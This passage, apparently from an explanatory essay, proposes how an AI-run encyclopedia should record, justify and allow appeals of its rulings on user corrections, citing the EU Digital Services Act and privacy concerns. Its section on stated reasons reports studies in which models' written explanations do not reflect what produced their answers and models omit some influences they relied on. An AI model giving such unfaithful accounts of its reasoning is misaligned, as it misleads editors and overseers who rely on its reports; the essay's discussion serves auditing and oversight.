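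This looks like a software fault rather than an attempt to hide anything, and it would have been easy to avoid. One field should record whether Grok accepted a suggestion in October, and another whether the highlighted passage still exists in March. The system should also add new entries to a log without overwriting old ones. If it reverses a ruling, the original should remain visible beside the reversal and its date.

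Outsiders can check Community Notes by running X's published code on the published ratings and comparing the results. An AI system's rulings are much harder to reproduce, because a model's answer can vary and the company may retire the version that gave it. If the company published the evidence and instructions for each ruling, others could at least put the same case to another model.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a good model for telling a user why the system rejected a correction, though it probably doesn't cover a company that merely declines to change its own encyclopedia. It requires a company that removes or restricts a user's post to send a statement of reasons describing the restriction, the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or term of service applied, and how to challenge the decision. A notice reading only "Highlighted section not found"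 would omit most of this information.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When a model writes that it accepted 1932 because of the archive page, the user's confident tone may have influenced it more. Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a small example from a 2025 Anthropic study, a model's explanation of a sum was unfaithful because it described carrying the one, when the model had added the numbers another way.

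*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether models' answers depended on the steps they wrote down. In general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on the sixth, a set of medical questions. When Grok-4 used its reasoning mode to judge whether a text was positive or negative, 1.4% of the steps were necessary, a lower share than without that mode.

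An unnecessary step can still be true, since a model might list three good sources when any one would have been enough. But the result means that a reader can't assume the ruling was based on the reasons in the record.

Models may also be selective about which influences they mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints while it solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. But *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than others. None of these experiments involved rulings on corrections, where a model has documents to cite and may behave differently.

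A developer can test a stated reason by removing the archive page from the input and asking for the ruling again. If the model still accepts 1932 with the same confidence on the user's word alone, the page was not decisive. The developer can also keep the page and remove the user's claim to be an engineer. A few hundred such tests on past cases would reveal more about how the system rules than its own explanations do.

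The record is useful even if the model's explanation is unfaithful. Anyone can open the saved page and check whether it gives 1932 and concerns the right bridge. If it does, the correction is well supported, however the model reached its ruling. An editor can also compare the ruling with similar ones and notice, for example, that the system rejected better evidence last month. The record should therefore consist mostly of quotations, dates and search terms that people can check, with very little space given to the model's account of its own thinking.

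### Appeals and repeated requests

Someone who loses a ruling should be able to appeal on the grounds that the system misread the evidence or missed a source. The appeal should go to a person, or at least to another company's model, with the saved evidence attached. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is a useful standard. It requires online platforms to accept complaints about their decisions for at least six months and to have qualified staff supervise the outcome instead of leaving it entirely to software.

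People can't review every appeal, so they should take the cases where an error could do serious harm, such as a false criminal accusation, and a random sample of the rest to measure how often the system gets appeals wrong. An outside regulator can't be the only place to appeal because it can take too long. In one of the noyb complaints, a person whose birthday was wrong has waited more than two years.

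Many requests will repeat old ones. If a request contains no new evidence, the system can resend its earlier reasons without searching again. This will matter more as people use AI to write complaints. Contacts with Ireland's Data Protection Commission rose 45% in 2025, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* attributes the increase across Europe largely to people drafting complaints with language models. A long, fluent complaint now takes almost no effort to write, so its length is weak evidence of how strongly the sender believes it.

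If the system relies on old records, an early mistake could defeat every later correction. The system should occasionally judge a repeated request without seeing the earlier ruling. If the new rulings often differ from the old ones, the records are preserving errors, and the developer should review the whole group of records. The system also has reason to take one fresh look when several people independently send the same objection, even if none of them has a new source.

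### The privacy of people who write in

A public record needs the evidence but seldom the name of the person who sent it. A random identifier can show that one account sent 8,000 suggestions without revealing whose account it is. The system should also summarise messages before publishing them, because a sentence like "My grandfather was the bridge's engineer" could identify the writer in a small town even with the name removed.

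Some people have to send private documents, such as a medical certificate, to support a correction about themselves. The system can record that it received the certificate, who issued it and what it established, then delete it once the time for an appeal has passed. The drawback is that auditors can no longer check the document, but keeping every certificate would mean storing more and more people's medical records.

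The record of a successful correction can also repeat the harm. A public entry reading "removed the claim that this man murdered his sons" would keep the accusation online beside his name, where another AI system might find it. The public version should say only that the system removed a false criminal accusation, and the full text should stay in a restricted copy for appeals. The public record of the bridge correction can include everything except who wrote in.
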